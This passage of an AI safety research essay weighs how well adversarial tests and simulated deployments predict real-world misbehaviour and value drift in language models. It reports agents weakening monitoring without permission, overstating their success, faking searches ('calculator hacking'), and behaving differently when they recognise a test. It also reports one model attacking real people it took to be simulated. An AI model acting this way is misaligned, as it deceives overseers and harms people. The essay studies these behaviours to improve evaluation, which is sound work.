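The rank prediction could hold despite a large gap if the same weakness made a model vulnerable to both selected and ordinary material. There is little evidence for this. In the table, the three models tested by Wang and colleagues rank in the same order on rewritten and ordinary data. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the scores on ordinary data differ so little that they may mostly reflect where each model started.

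Guo and colleagues provide a weak counterexample. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with two versions that had received extra safety training. After training on a hundred random harmless examples, the three models complied with 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4% of harmful requests, respectively. After training on a hundred that one method selected to do little damage, they complied with 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%, which reverses the ranking. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the results suggest that a ranking can depend on which harmless examples the tester uses.

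### How natural items can form an unnatural set

Every item in a selected set may be ordinary while the set as a whole is extremely unlikely. Dolly has about 15,000 examples. If an adversary selects 100 of them, a random draw of 100 will contain on average

100 × 100 / 15,000 ≈ 0.67

of the adversary's choices. The chance that it contains five or more is below one in a thousand, and the chance that it contains all 100 is effectively zero. A rule that admits only natural items therefore doesn't limit the adversary to natural histories. The order of the items can be unnatural too, for instance if an agent learns ten exceptions to a rule before it ever sees the rule.

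*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* notes that datasets can transmit signals that nobody can observe in individual data points, so inspecting items one at a time won't reveal them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied subsets that made models more sycophantic or misaligned, taken from a real collection of human preferences. They also developed a way to describe in words what a dataset teaches as a whole. When they tested it on number sequences from a model that had been told to love a particular animal, the method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A tester could use a similar method to check whether a set of harmless notes has an overall slant that no single note reveals.

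Random draws are more varied than real histories. A company's training data, for instance, may all come from one department and lean the same way without anyone selecting it. D_ran may therefore understate natural drift even when D_sel greatly overstates it.

One solution is to let the adversary choose among whole histories instead of individual items. A tester could take the memories of 1,000 real users, load each into a fresh copy of the agent, and record the largest drift. Every history would be natural, including its order and repetitions, because it came from real use. If the users were a random sample, the tester could use the rule of three to be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar users have histories that cause more drift than the recorded maximum.

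## What records from deployed systems add

Companies that run widely used models hold far larger records of ordinary use than any laboratory could create. OpenAI has used its records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, and then checked the forecasts against real use. It based some forecasts on ordinary conversations and others on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Comparing the two sets of forecasts tests whether results under adversarial conditions predict what happens in ordinary ones, although it measures misbehaviour rather than value drift.

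### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to a list.
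4. Have another model grade every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or lying about tools. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, although they improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

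In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted and real rates of behaviours had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, with a median error of 1.5-fold. This correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because some behaviours are many times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives 0.87.

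The simulation also failed to beat that naive forecast in the team's preregistered test. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, it was more accurate for 8. That subset favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is always wrong there, and nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change.

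The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A seeded-memory test could also go wrong if its tools behave unrealistically, even if the planted notes are natural.

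Simulated tool results can be realistic, though. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model imitated the results of tool calls, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. When another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitator had none of these resources.

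### Forecasts from adversarial prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts from real users that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts for nine kinds of disallowed content with forecasts based on these adversarially selected prompts. When a behaviour's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between successive models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7.

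Much of that gap comes from extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the adversarial prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict a direction for it, which accounts for three of their six misses. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7 of 10. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16, while guessing would get about 12.

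The team also tried to convert adversarial results into real rates. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(unsafe share on adversarial prompts) + β

They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. This is the misbehaviour version of the claim that the size of natural drift can be calculated from susceptibility using a known rule. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

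| Behaviour | Estimate from adversarial prompts | Estimate from simulation | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

For seven of the nine behaviours, the rule's forecast was within a factor of about two of the outcome, which is surprisingly good for a line fitted to three points. It failed badly on non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two behaviours for which the adversarial prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from GPT-5.4. So the adversarial test was least informative about the behaviours on which it found no failures. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine, but the team corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat this result as confirmed.

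The same figures allow a small test of the rank prediction, again for misbehaviour instead of drift. Across the eight behaviours other than extremism, the rank correlation between the four models' adversarial scores and their real rates averages about 0.35, with values from −0.8 to 0.8. The worst case is violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5 had the lowest adversarial score and the highest real rate. Four closely related models are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but a buyer who relied on the adversarial scores would often have chosen badly.

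Adversarial tests may predict ordinary behaviour better when testers build them from failures in the same kind of work. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built adversarial tests from the failures and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This finding concerns fixing known problems and doesn't show that the tests would rank different agents correctly.

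### The same method with public conversations

Because outsiders can't see OpenAI's private records, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates correlated at 0.65 with the real ones. Ranking the models separately for each behaviour gave an average rank correlation of 0.57 across 18 behaviours.

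Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the behaviours most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents do.

The study also contains the strongest result so far for the rank prediction. A judge model checked replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and flagged anything it classified as misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking of models with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.973.

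One possible reason is that a single weakness causes trouble under both kinds of conditions. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both scores might mostly reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions or handles uncertainty, so newer models may simply do better on both. Researchers on image classifiers corrected for baseline accuracy to address this problem, but nobody has made that correction here. The 11 models also came from several developers and differed widely, which makes them easier to rank than four successive versions of GPT-5.

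### One reply is not months of use

Deployment simulation measures how often a fixed model misbehaves in a single reply, not how an agent's values change over months. The rate of misbehavior might stay steady while an agent's priorities shift, or rise because its users have started asking for riskier things.

Williams and colleagues looked at misbehaviour week by week during each model's deployment. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes in users' requests or in OpenAI's instructions to the model could explain this without any change in the model's values. A rising rate of misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence of value drift unless the requests stay the same.

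Records of agents at work have a similar limit. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions but didn't follow any one agent from month to month. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce. In the public sessions, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time and severely overstated their success 1.8% of the time. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The difference suggests that how often agents do these things in real use depends on who uses them and for what.

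None of these records measures the values of a single agent with persistent memory over time, so they can't show whether natural drift stays below measured susceptibility or whether more susceptible agents drift further. Better laboratory tests won't fill this gap by themselves, because testers can't fabricate long natural histories.

A developer could fill this gap by extending deployment simulation to memory. It would save a copy of each consenting user's agent memory every month, then later give the same model the same requests with January's copy and with June's. Because the model and the requests don't change, any difference beyond the normal variation between repeated runs must come from the memory. If the developer had also run a seeded-memory test in January, it could check that test's predictions directly. The comparison would miss changes in weights, and a judge would still have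 to distinguish value drift from sensible adaptation to a user.

### When the model recognises the test

An agent that notices a planted note may resist it and still drift in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the planted notes and ignores those, while the others each move it by s. The average measured effect is

(1 − q)s

With q = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the agent appears to move by only 0.05 per note, although an ordinary note of the same kind would move it by 0.5. Recognition can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent with q = 0.2 and s = 0.2 appears to move by 0.16 per note, so it looks about three times as susceptible as the first when it is less than half as susceptible.

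Models are very good at telling traditional tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to drive most of these judgements.

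GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested much less often when nobody asked about it. Its written reasoning referred to being in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share), 1.2% of tests for gaming a task's scoring, and 0.018% of real conversations. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

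Newer models seem to consider far more often whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

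A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently. The clearest sign that it can is in peralice (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment, but it suggests that a test can become misleading between one version of a model and the next.

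Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 suggests a wider effect but doesn't show its direction. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, signs inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed if the model hadn't recognized the test.

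There is also good evidence that models do not always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and naming the right purpose had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. An agent that mistakes a seeded-memory test for a check on whether it remembers user preferences might therefore follow the planted notes more readily than it would in real use.

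A model may also act recklessly because it believes its situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its security test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Tests could therefore overestimate susceptibility as well as underestimate it, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests in general.

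Testers can at least find out how conspicuous their planted notes are by hiding each one among a real user's notes and asking a separate copy of the model to pick it out. If the copy does no better than chance, recognition is less likely to have distorted the result. Notes that agents wrote during real work should be the hardest to spot, just as GPT-5.2 flagged replayed conversations about as rarely as real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) only measures recognition and does not try to remove it.

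### Forecasting rare drift without an attack

Ordinary samples seldom contain rare events, and OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Researchers can look for such events by attacking the system, or by extrapolating from the most extreme cases in an ordinary sample.

Jones and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2025. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), they estimate how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce a bad behaviour when a model answers it repeatedly. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the highest such probability among the far larger number of prompts the model will receive after release.

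The same idea could apply to drift. In the simplest case, the number of agents beyond a given level of drift falls by a constant factor for each further step, and the largest drift among n agents is roughly

D_max = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 agents after six months of ordinary use. A hundred have drifted by more than 0.10, ten by more than 0.15 and one by more than 0.20. The threshold rises by 0.05 each time the number of agents above it falls tenfold. If that pattern continues, the largest drift among a million agents should be around 0.35. The developer can make this estimate without anyone trying to change the agents' values, and it applies to the interactions that agents have in ordinary use.

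Later results are encouraging but come from a different setting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from a random 30% of the paraphrases could be used to model the risk from the other 70%. This is an easy test because nearly every request probably had paraphrases in both groups. The requests were also openly harmful, so the study doesn't show that the method works on ordinary use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to make their worst risk scores easier to forecast.

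Extrapolation works only if the rarest cases arise in the same way as the less rare ones in the sample. If most agents drift slightly because they overgeneralise their users' preferences, we can learn little from them about an agent that changes abruptly after an unusual reward, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did after its refund. The sample must also cover enough time. Six months of records can support a forecast for more agents over six months, but a forecast for the second year requires an assumption about whether drift keeps growing, levels off or fades.
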